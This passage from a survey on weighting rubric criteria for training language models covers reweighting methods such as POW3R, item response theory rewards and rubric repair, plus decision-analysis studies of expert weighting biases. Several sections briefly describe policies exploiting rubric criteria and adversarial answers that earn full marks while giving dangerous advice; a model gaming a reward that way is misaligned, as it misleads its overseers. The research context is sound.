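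Putting the indicators on the same scale solves only part of the problem, because correlated indicators reinforce each other. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, each explains 66% of the variance in the total, while publications explain 23%.

Because effective weights can be negative, Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much the variance of the index would fall on average if one indicator were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrollment had a weight of 11% and income per person had 33%, but fixing either one would have reduced the variance by nearly the same amount, 81% for enrollment and 84% for income. An index of sustainability gave two components equal weights, but fixing one would have reduced the variance by roughly two-thirds, and fixing the other by less than a tenth.

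Choosing better weights often can't close the gap. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would produce the intended importance for five indices, and for four of them the solution included negative weights. A developer would have had to penalize countries or universities for doing well on something the index was supposed to reward.

A ranking is misleading if an indicator meant to matter has no influence on it, but when every rollout meets a rubric criterion, the policy may have learned what the criterion was meant to teach. Training also has a problem that rankings mostly avoid, because pass rates change as the policy learns. Weights that produce the intended influence at one step may therefore not do so later.

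### Reweighting during training

Tyagi and colleagues measured the problem on 1,300 prompts. They called a criterion dead if no rollout met it and saturated if every rollout did. For two untrained policies, 20% to 33% of criteria were dead and 17% to 26% were saturated. Dead and saturated criteria together accounted for 45% to 51% of the weight. The weights people had assigned were almost uncorrelated with how much the marks varied between rollouts, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria gave no signal.

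Their method, POW3R, multiplies each human weight by a factor that starts at 1. After each epoch, or pass through the training prompts, it computes the standard deviation of a criterion's marks across 16 rollouts, $s_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$ plus a tiny correction. It then divides $s_j$ by the weighted average $\bar s$ for the criterion's category, such as accuracy or style, and updates the factor $\alpha_j$:

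$$\alpha_j^{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\alpha_j + 0.2\;\mathrm{clip}_{[0.67,\,1.5]}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{s_j}{\bar s}\right)$$

POW3R gives more weight to criteria that some rollouts meet and others miss, and less to criteria that all rollouts meet or all miss. It then rescales the weights so that every category has the same total.

If the pass rates in the infant rubric stayed the same for many epochs and all five pieces of advice were in one category, POW3R would shrink the referral's 10 points toward 6.7. Temperature would rise from 4 to 6, fluids from 3 to 4.5, and comfort and follow-up from 3 to about 3.4. The effective weights would change much less. The referral would stay at 0%, while temperature would go from 51% to 56%, fluids from 29% to 31%, and comfort and follow-up from 10% to 6.5% each. GRPO already ignores constants and rescales the remaining differences, so weight on a saturated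 criterion isn't wasted in the way a reader might infer from the 45% to 51% figure. POW3R matters because it changes the balance among criteria that do vary and between categories.

The researchers trained three policies on HealthBench and three on a new set of 10,000 prompts with images, averaging three runs for each result. POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. Eighteen of these used outside benchmarks for vision-language models, where many of the differences were tiny. The rubric scores are more informative:

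| Policy and test | Untrained | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

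Giving each category the same total weight, with no adaptation, accounts for 0.8 to 1.7 points of the gain over the weighted sum, and adaptation adds another 0.8 to 2.2 points. An all-or-nothing reward barely changed the policies, unlike in *AdvancedIF*.

Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than whichever of the two other methods was slower. Against the faster one, the range is 2 to 3.5 times. The figures come from one policy, which they tested every 83 steps.

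The timing of POW3R's lead is also odd. With the paper's batch settings, the first 83 steps cover at most 2,656 of the 8,000 training prompts, so few if any factors should have changed by then, and POW3R's reward should be nearly the same as the one with equal categories. Yet POW3R was already ahead at step 83, with a score the other method took 332 steps to reach. Either the program updates the factors sooner than the paper describes, or the early lead has another cause.

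Weights can depend on room for improvement rather than contrast. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight toward criteria that the policy often misses. POW3R treats pass rates of 10% and 90% alike because their variance is the same, while a rule based on room for improvement favors the criterion with the 10% rate. A rare success then counts for more, but a group with no successes still provides no training signal.

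*RuACT* (2026) divides saturated criteria into more detailed ones. A language model proposes the new criteria, and the method keeps up to three that some but not all current rollouts meet. For the infant rubric, these might check whether the referral comes first and whether it tells the parent to go today. The original criterion and its new parts share the original weight, so the added detail doesn't increase the total weight.

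### Scoring answers like exams

A more radical proposal drops the experts' points from the reward altogether. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from questions of unequal quality. They assume that each answer has a single underlying quality, $z$, and that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion:

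$$P(g_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z - b_k)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_k$ is how steeply that chance rises around that point. A criterion with high discrimination separates slightly better answers from slightly worse ones, while bad answers meet a criterion with low discrimination almost as often as good ones do.

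A small neural network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and criterion, and new marks refine its predictions during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of an answer's marks, with a mild pull toward the average:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_k \log P(g_k \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

For example, take three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, discriminations of 1, and $\sigma = 1$. An answer that meets only the easiest criterion gets a reward of −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets −0.25. An answer that misses only the hardest gets +0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets +0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both answers in each pair the same reward.

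Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics. With their reward, the model's answers met on average 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than with the weighted sum, and 0.8 percentage points more than with POW3R. The margins were the same when they weighted the criteria by the rubrics' points, even though their reward ignores those points. POW3R beat the weighted sum by 0.9 percentage points, which is useful confirmation of its advantage from a team that did not develop it.

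These margins are small, and each comes from one training run. The paper's confidence intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. With one other policy, the new reward did 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum, and with another it did 0.1 points better. Its clearest advantage with Qwen3.5-4B was on harder criteria in medicine and science, where it led by 2.8 to 5.6 points.

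Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating difficulty. Fixing every discrimination at 1 hardly affected how well the model predicted one mark from the others. When the researchers took difficulty from recent pass rates instead of the network, the advantage over the weighted sum nearly disappeared, perhaps because eight rollouts give a noisy estimate.

The method can also save money by judging only the criteria that should reveal the most about the current answers. Using half the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum that used all of them, and each medical or science training step took about a quarter less time.

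The assumption that all criteria measure a single quality is hard to accept for the infant rubric. Answer A meets only one of the five positive criteria, so the model would rate it as weak unless the referral criterion had very high discrimination. The model doesn't represent the pediatrician's view that the referral is worth more than the other four criteria together. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics whose criteria all measure one shared target, and suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several targets.

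### Adding criteria and repairing them

Reweighting and item response theory work only on criteria that have already been written. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria during training. Its method, OnlineRubrics, pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. A language model compares them, writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and gives each criterion a weight. Eight comparisons per prompt yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed.

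One example question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary fact about solubility. Comparing the two answers reveals a difference that the expert might have wanted to reward.

Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the gradient, or direction of the training update, under the true reward, and let $g_R$ be the gradient under the written rubric. Then

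$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to its parameters. The error can't exceed this number times the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding those criteria lowers the limit. But this works only if the new criteria and their weights are correct, and a bad criterion adds its own error.

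Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2 on general prompts after training with OnlineRubrics and 61.0 after training on the human rubrics alone. On science and math prompts, it scored 41.5 with OnlineRubrics and 39.2 with the human rubrics alone. These tests used only human-written criteria, so the policy couldn't raise its score by satisfying criteria invented by the language model. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions, its win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the larger gain.

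Writing new criteria by comparing answers was only slightly better than writing them from one answer at a time, which scored 62.9 and 40.9 on the human rubrics. The main benefit there evidently came from having more criteria based on actual answers.

Another approach, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes the rubric, and another tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other criteria remain sound. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

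An attacker could score 100% on the infant rubric by including all five pieces of advice, leaving out aspirin, and telling the parent to give the baby an adult dose of another medicine. Replacing the aspirin criterion with one about any unsafe medicine or dose might fix this.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was only 71.7%.

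In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On BiGGen-Bench, a broad test of written answers, they beat the strongest competitor by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. Language models wrote all of these rubrics, but experts could use the attacks too. A pediatrician could probably judge one dangerous answer that had received a perfect score faster than she could think of every possible omission.

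### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but, at each training step, randomly removes a share of the criteria for a prompt and scores all the rollouts on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The method needs no extra judging, and tests still use the full rubric.

If it keeps three of the five pieces of advice in the infant rubric, the referral is included in 60% of steps. A wins those steps because B can get at most 7 points from the other two criteria. If A and B are the only rollouts, training favors A on balance, even though B wins by 13 to 10 on the full list. Scoring fewer minor criteria at once makes it harder for them to outweigh the referral. The drawback is that the referral has no influence in the other 40% of steps.

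The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on other prompts with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test scores rose and then fell as training continued.

| Test and reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
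| ResearchQA, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout, but a developer needs the more expensive judge to identify the peak. Removing 20% to 50% of medical criteria did no harm or helped, while removing 60% lowered the average by half a point.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it did better than independent removal on both tests at every model size.

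The same experiments produced the strongest evidence against POW3R. It averaged 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary reward, although their best scores were almost the same. POW3R also had the highest share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected. The comparison consists of one run on medical prompts, but bias against POW3R is unlikely to explain the result, since Tyagi is an author of both papers.

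Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. Variation in the marks may also come from the judge. If every answer gives the referral but the judge misses it 10% of the time, the marks have the same variance as if the policy had left it out 10% of the time. With the earlier pass rates for the other criteria, these errors would make up 53% of the variance in the reward. POW3R would then increase the referral's factor in response to noise.

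### Does a moving reward still express the experts' judgment?

One objection to changing the weights is that an expert who gave the referral +10 did not agree to 6.7. As with equal weights, the change matters little if the policy can write an answer that meets every criterion. If it can't, the weights used in training also affect which criteria the finished model gives up to meet others.

POW3R limits how far its weights can depart from the expert's. Its factors stay between 0.67 and 1.5, so the ratio of two weights within a category can change by a factor of at most about 2.2. A 10-point criterion will therefore always outweigh a 3-point one in the same category, but a 4-point criterion might not. The pediatrician's swing weights would also keep their order in the comparison that matters most. She gave the referral 0.50 and the other four pieces of advice 0.20 in total, and even the most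 unfavorable factors would leave the referral ahead by 0.335 to 0.30. The written points already favored the minor advice, and POW3R could widen that gap.

The factors also change slowly. After every rollout has included the referral for a long time, its factor is close to 0.67. If the policy then starts to omit the referral, the factor moves only a fifth of the way toward its new target each epoch, and the paper's runs lasted fewer than three epochs.

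OnlineRubrics departs further from the experts' judgments. On general prompts, it adds about eight criteria to an average of 10 written by humans, so a language model writes over 40% of the list and sets the weights for its own part. With item response theory, experts choose the criteria but don't decide how much each one counts. Its scores are also harder to explain, because the effect of one mark depends on all the others.

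Supporters reply that the experts' weights can stay fixed for evaluation even if the weights used in training change. Tyagi and colleagues scored every policy with the original weights, and used HealthBench's official scoring on the medical prompts. Policies trained with their changing reward scored higher than those trained with a reward based on the original weights. A teacher might similarly spend most of a lesson on what the class finds difficult without changing how the final exam is marked.

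The reply holds only if the evaluation can detect failure. In the dropout experiments on medical prompts, the training judge gave both 8B policies about 98% on the full rubrics in the last 200 steps. The stronger judge, using physicians' rubrics for other prompts, scored them two points apart, and its scores for both had declined. Fixed weights therefore offer little protection if the evaluation uses the same judge and criteria as training.

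## Do experts give the same weights when asked differently?

Most of the methods described so far use experts' points somewhere, if only to score the finished model. That is justified only if the points reflect the experts' judgment rather than how the question was asked. One test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as how finely a list divides a topic, and see whether the same person gives the same weights. Decision analysts have run such tests since the 1970s, mostly on students choosing cars, jobs or apartments.

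### Dividing a topic

Analysts often arrange criteria in a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and detailed attributes below. In a 1988 experiment, Weber and colleagues asked participants to weight trees whose three objectives were divided into three, four, five or six attributes in total. The more detailed parts of a tree got significantly more weight under several weighting techniques. The researchers attribute this to people thinking more readily of things that are spelled out for them.

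*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews five later experiments on splitting. In all five, dividing an objective again changed its weight. In some, the bias appeared even though the researchers had told participants to avoid it.

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training reduce this bias. University students and local residents considered a real dispute over how to regulate a lake and river system, and assigned weights in trees that divided the same topics into different numbers of parts. Most of the students avoided the bias. Nearly all of the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a topic grew in proportion to its number of parts. The residents presumably knew the lake better than the students did, so knowing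 the subject was evidently not enough to prevent the bias. The students' success may not carry over to ordinary use, since some of them treated the task as a calculation exercise in keeping the bias small.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest how the bias arises. They propose that people start by giving every item on a list the same weight, then adjust toward what they really think but stop too soon. A simplified version of the idea is

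$$w_{\text{stated}} = \frac{\gamma}{n} + (1-\gamma)\,w_{\text{true}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $\gamma$ is the pull of the equal starting point, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose the pediatrician's true weights for the five pieces of advice are her swing weights, which give the referral 71% of the total and fluids 6%. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, she states 46% for the referral and 13% for fluids. That alone is enough to make Answer B beat Answer A, the one with the referral. If someone then divides fluids into three items, the list has seven items, the weight on fluids rises to 24%, and the referral drops to 43%.

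Comparing the weights from two versions of the list makes it possible to correct them. The total for fluids rose by 0.114, while its share under equal weights rose from 1/5 to 3/7, or by 0.229. Dividing 0.114 by 0.229 gives a $\gamma$ of 0.5, and solving the formula backward recovers the true 6%. Jacobi and Hobbs did something similar with employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system. Each employee gave one set of weights for the whole list at once and another branch by branch. The differences fitted the theory, and Jacobi and Hobbs used their model to estimate the weights without the bias.

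The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong both times and that the expert's true weights stay the same. It also requires the expert to answer fairly consistently. In the example, an error of 0.02 in one of the two weights for fluids would change the estimate of $\gamma$ by about 0.1.

Marttunen and colleagues looked for a simpler tendency to give every objective equal weight and didn't find it. In 96 sets of weights from real environmental and energy decisions, the lowest weight for a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43. This result doesn't contradict Jacobi and Hobbs, because a person who starts from equal weights and adjusts them too little still ends up with unequal weights.

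### What averages hide

Much of the early evidence consists of averages over groups. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) objects that such averages don't describe individuals and tend toward equal weights. Suppose three experts all use the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but each objective is ranked first by one expert, second by another and third by the other. Every objective then averages 0.33, so the group appears to consider them equally important although none of the experts does.

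The criticism limits what the averages can show, but it doesn't account for the splitting bias. If everyone gave a topic the same total weight before and after it was split, the average total would stay the same. A change in the average therefore means that some people changed their weights, though it doesn't show how many did or whether others moved the opposite way.

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives an example of how far one person can differ from the group. Participants weighted two objectives as wholes and then in parts, with one objective split into two parts and the other into four. The average weight of the four-part objective rose from about half of the total when weighted whole to 0.64 when weighted in parts. But one participant in the same group gave it almost the same weight both ways, 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts.

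Pöyhönen, Hans Vrolijk and Hämäläinen published the full experiment as *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001). They found that dividing an objective does change the weight individuals give it, but can lower the weight as well as raise it. They attribute this to people using numbers mainly to rank items, after which the analyst scales the weights to add up to 1. For example, someone might give two objectives 100 and 80 points. If the second objective is then divided in two, the person might give the three items 100, 80 and 50, which raises the second objective's share from 80/180 (44%) to 130/230 (57%). If the first objective is divided instead and its parts seem minor, the person might give them 50 and 30 and the other objective 100, which lowers the first objective's share from 56% to 44%.

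Weights calculated from ranks can shift even if the expert is completely consistent, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also pointed out. With rank-order centroid weights, which depend only on the order of the criteria, Answer A beat Answer B by 0.65 to 0.59. Suppose the pediatrician splits fluids into three equally valuable items whose total value to her is unchanged. Each is worth less to her than comfort, so they take the last three places in a list of eight. The referral's weight falls from 0.41 to 0.34, and the combined weight of the fluids items rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Comfort rises from 0.03 to 0.08 only because three items now rank below it. If B includes all the advice on fluids, it wins by 0.66 to 0.55.

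### Ignoring the range

A criterion's weight should reflect the difference between the worst and best performance on it, so the weight should grow if that range grows. If an objective is split into parts, each part covers only some of the original range, so it should get less weight than the whole. If people don't reduce the weights enough, the parts together get too much weight. Range insensitivity may therefore be one cause of the splitting bias.

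Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives in multiattribute utility measurement?*, asked psychology students to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for natural gas plants. The students then weighted them again after the researchers widened or narrowed the range of one attribute, such as the number of break-ins per year. The researchers had told them to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave usable answers, each for two problems. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, about what guessing would produce, and only one was correct. However, using the students' revised weights instead of the correct ones would have changed the best option in only three of the 40 cases.

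The researchers then tried a much easier problem with another 69 students. A buyer choosing among cars that get 10 to 30 miles per gallon considers gas mileage twice as important as weight. Then someone doubles the mileage of every car. The cars now get 20 to 60 miles per gallon, so the difference between the worst and best mileage has doubled, and mileage should count four times as much as weight. Of the 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no, and five gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 read instructions saying that the weights should change. Most of those who gave usable answers changed them in the wrong direction, though the wording may have confused them.

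Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber introduced a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if people adjust a weight as much as the theory requires when an attribute's range changes, and 0 if they don't adjust it at all. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), they found that weights changed too little both when people compared importance directly and when the researchers inferred the weights by regression, though the regression weights came closer to the required change. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009), Monat lists their index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34.

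How much people adjust their weights to an attribute's range depends heavily on how they are asked. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs, in which people change one of two options until they like both equally.

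The difference could change which answer wins in the infant example. Suppose the pediatrician gave the referral 10 points while picturing an answer that says nothing about seeing a doctor. She then realizes that the model might tell the parent to wait until Monday, which she considers twice as bad, so the referral should get 20 points. If the index is the share of the necessary change that she makes, she would raise the weight to about 11 points with direct rating and about 16 with swing weighting. The other four pieces of advice total 13 points, so A would win with the swing weights and lose with the direct ratings.

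### Different methods, different weights

The standard weighting methods are all supposed to measure the same thing, so they should produce the same weights for the same person. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) tested this on 407 people recruited over the internet, mostly students. Each participant thought of three jobs they might realistically take, chose two to five criteria, and weighted those criteria using five methods in random order.

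All five methods ranked the three jobs identically for 56% of participants and put the same job first for 69%. The other 31% would have received different advice from different methods, even with only three jobs to choose from. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, participants rated how well the results matched their opinions at between 2.4 and 2.8 for every method, so their ratings didn't show which advice was better.

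The table shows how widely the weights were spread. In SMART, people give the least important criterion 10 points and rate the others upward from there. The pairwise method is Saaty's, with two versions of its scale. The ranges are for groups that used different versions of this method.

| Method | Average ratio of first to second weight | Average ratio of largest to smallest, five criteria |
|---|---|---|
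| Swing | 1.2–1.5 | 3.5 |
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 | 3.9 |
| Trade-off | 1.4–1.6 | 4.8 |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 | 6.2 |
| Pairwise, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 | 5.6–6.5 |
| Pairwise, 1 to 9 | 3.8–3.9 | 7.1–7.4 |

Much of the variation comes from the numbers each method offers. In the pairwise method, the phrase "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. Participants chose it about equally often on both scales (22% and 18% of comparisons), so the researchers' choice of scale largely determined the weights. People also limit themselves to certain numbers when a method allows any number. In swing weighting, 62% used only multiples of ten, and only 2% used a number below 10.

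These habits weaken the case for swing weighting. It gave the right result for the feverish baby because the imaginary pediatrician gave the referral 100 points and comfort only 6, a ratio of almost 17. If the ratio were 3.5, each of the other four pieces of advice would be worth at least 28% of the referral, so together they would outweigh it. Participants probably chose only criteria that mattered to them, so the true differences may have been smaller than those in a medical rubric. But a rubric's author can't count on experts to use extreme numbers just because the method allows them.

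Different weights don't always lead to different decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models*, a 1982 study by Schoemaker and Waid, compared weighting methods using 70 people who received payments as an incentive to take the task seriously. The weights differed systematically between methods, and those from direct rating were closer together than those from the other methods. Yet Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that all the methods led to similar rankings of the options.

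### Asking the same question twice

Experts can give different weights when asked the same question on different days. Experiments on splitting criteria or changing their ranges therefore need a baseline for how much weights vary when the question is simply repeated.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment gives a rough estimate of how much weights vary by chance when people are asked twice. Students gave weights, then gave them again after the ranges of the attributes changed. The weights averaged 0.24 and moved up or down by an average of 0.02, with a largest change of 0.10. The new ranges called for an average change of about 0.06. The students barely responded to the new ranges, so most of the movement was probably noise. But they gave both sets of weights in the same session and may have remembered their first answers. The differences might well be larger after several weeks.

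Research on what people would pay for public goods covers longer periods. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that studies that question people at two different times generally find significant differences in their preferences. These results are weak evidence about how physicians weight medical advice. They come from choices between packages with a price, and public opinion about a coastline may really change over time, whereas the standard of good care usually changes slowly.

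### What the biases would do to a rubric

Suppose the expert splits the infant rubric's 3-point item on fluids into three items on how much to give, how often, and which signs of dehydration to look for. If each is worth 2 points, fluids now count for 6 points instead of 3, even though nobody has decided that they matter more. The positive total rises from 23 to 26, so the referral's share falls from 10/23 (43%) to 10/26 (38%). If Answer B meets all three new items, its lead grows from 0.57 against 0.43 to 0.62 against 0.38.

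The effect on training can be larger. In the earlier example, half of the rollouts included advice on fluids, which had an effective weight of 29%. That weight rises to 62% if rollouts always meet or miss the three new items together, but only to 35% if they meet each item independently. Three items that restate one piece of advice therefore inflate its effective weight more than three that check different things.

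An expert could stay consistent by giving each new item 1 point. But if there are four items, consistency is impossible on a whole-number scale because the smallest total is 4. It is never possible with equal weights, because every added item adds its full weight to the total.

The claim that experts who write AI rubrics have these biases is an inference. The participants in the experiments were mostly students, with some local residents and utility employees, and they were not grading written answers. One reason to expect similar biases is that rubric points are usually direct ratings, the method whose weights changed least when the ranges changed in Fischer's experiments. Another is that rubric writers seldom have a fixed total to distribute, so they don't have to take points from one topic when they add detail to another. But physicians can consult a professional standard, so they may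 be less easily swayed by a list's layout than students who were forming new preferences about gas plants.

A developer could test this by asking each expert to weight a rubric twice, several weeks apart. For half of the experts, the second version would split one topic into three items. The other half would get the original version again, to measure how much their weights vary when the rubric stays the same. The developer should compare each expert's total weight for the topic before averaging across experts, since increases and decreases could cancel out.

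### Reducing the biases

Training may help. *There is hope in attribute weighting* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2000) reports that people showed less bias once they understood the weighting method and knew about the biases. However, the groups were small, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The local residents' results in the lake study are also a reason not to rely on instruction alone.

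A more direct remedy is to have experts divide the points among broad topics before they see the detailed items. Fluids would then keep its 3 points however many items it had. Marttunen and colleagues describe several projects that hid the details in this way. However, their analysis of 61 environmental and energy cases suggests that weighting by topic creates another problem, which they call asymmetry bias. People seem reluctant to give broad topics very high or very low weights, so an item gets more weight if its topic has few items. Suppose one topic has two items, another has five, and all seven are equally important. Each item should get 1/7 of the weight, or about 0.14. If the expert gives each topic half the weight, the items in the smaller topic get 0.25 each and those in the larger one get 0.10.

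Of 103 sets of weights from unevenly divided trees, 71% gave items in the smallest branch more weight on average than items in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal totals. This may not all be bias, since analysts might divide some topics into many items because each one is minor. But it is a reason for caution about reward formulas such as POW3R, which give every category of criteria the same total weight. These formulas prevent a category from gaining weight by being divided into more criteria, but they make each criterion's weight depend on how many others share its category.

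Long lists can give minor objectives too much combined weight, even without unequal branches. In three of the cases, with 17 to 27 objectives each, the five to eight least important objectives together had as much weight as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues warn that many minor objectives can override a major one, and suggest leaving out the least important. A rubric's author could likewise drop minor items or cap their combined points.

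Monat proposes dealing with range insensitivity by changing the scores instead of the weights. The expert would set the ends of each scale using the best and worst cases from experience, not just the options at hand. Price could then keep a large weight in every decision, because cars that differ by only $200 would get almost the same score on it. A standard rubric can't do this, since a yes-or-no mark gives every failure a zero. It would need either a separate weight for each conversation or partial credit, so that a response that leaves out a referral scores near 1 when the omission does little harm.

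Pöyhönen recommends that an analyst check for these biases during the interview, for example by splitting an attribute into parts and asking the person to explain any change in its total weight. She advises combining several weighting methods, because contradictions between their results give the person something specific to reconsider. For the infant rubric, the analyst could show the pediatrician that her total for fluids had doubled and ask whether she now thinks fluids are worth more than half as much as the referral.

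## How far do experts disagree, and how should their judgments be combined?

Until now, a single pediatrician has written and weighted the infant rubric. A colleague might disagree with her about which criteria belong and leave out comfort. He might keep comfort but weight it differently, at 8 points. Or he might accept her criteria and weights but mark an answer differently, by counting "see a doctor soon" as an urgent referral. Most data from AI benchmarks concern how answers are marked. Researchers have collected much less on which criteria belong, and very little on weights.

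### Which criteria belong

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria. Other experts then reviewed the criteria and found 93.9% justified. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), reviewers wanted improvements to 41.4% of the criteria for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The two results are compatible, because *ProfBench* counted objections during drafting, while *PRBench* checked the criteria after a second expert had edited each rubric.

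Neither figure shows what the reviewers would have written themselves. Approving an item is easier than thinking of it, and a review of listed criteria can't reveal missing ones. A better test would have two experts write rubrics for the same prompt without seeing each other's work.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports this test on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote three separate rubrics for each coding task. The three sets of rubrics were similar on average. Each had between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria per task, and the average share of weight on each broad aspect of quality differed by at most half a percentage point. But the particular criteria differed enough to change the scores. Across 400 pieces of code, scores varied about four times as much between rubrics (a standard deviation of 0.081) as between repeated gradings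 with the same rubric (0.020). Experts with different training would probably differ more than three runs of one model.

One way to combine lists of criteria is to keep only what everyone proposes. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three different models each suggest 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question, and kept those that all three suggested in some form. Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, rated 99.3% of the shared criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of criteria from a single model. The comparison covered only 17 questions.

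Requiring unanimity removes eccentric criteria, but it can also remove a good one that only one or two contributors thought of, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If two of three pediatricians forget Reye's syndrome, the infant rubric loses its aspirin criterion. A panel could avoid this by letting any member propose a criterion and then having everyone vote on the full list.

### How much each criterion weighs

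The PRBench experts chose one of six levels for each criterion, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then picked a number within that level's range. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing a level first reduces noise, but they don't report how closely two experts' weights agree. The reviewers judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, not whether its weight was right. Weights near the ends of the scale were more common in law than in finance. That could reflect higher stakes in legal questions or just a difference in how the two groups of experts use numbers.

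Better data on weights come from universities. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each of five parts of a thesis. They compared the averages with the weights in RubiSCoT, an AI grading system whose developers had set the weights using their own expert judgment. The typical gap was 4.3 percentage points, but some were much larger. For example, the developers gave 16 points more than the supervisors to how well an introduction positions the thesis within its academic field. The supervisors gave more weight to how the introduction frames the problem and whether its sources are relevant. The paper reports only the supervisors' averages, so it doesn't show how far individual supervisors disagree.

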